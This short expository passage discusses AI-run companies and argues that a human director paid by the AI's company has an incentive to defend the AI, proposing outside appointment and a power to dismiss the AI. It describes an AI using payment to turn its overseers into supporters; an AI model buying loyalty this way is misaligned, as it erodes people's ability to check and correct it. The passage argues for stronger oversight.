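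The people an AI pays to help it could become its first supporters. Suppose the law requires a human director for every company that an AI runs, and the AI's company pays her $200,000 a year to sign whatever it drafts. A court can hold her responsible, but she has a reason to defend the AI because she will lose her salary if it loses its position. The rule would protect people better if someone outside the company appointed and paid her, and if she could dismiss the AI without losing her job.
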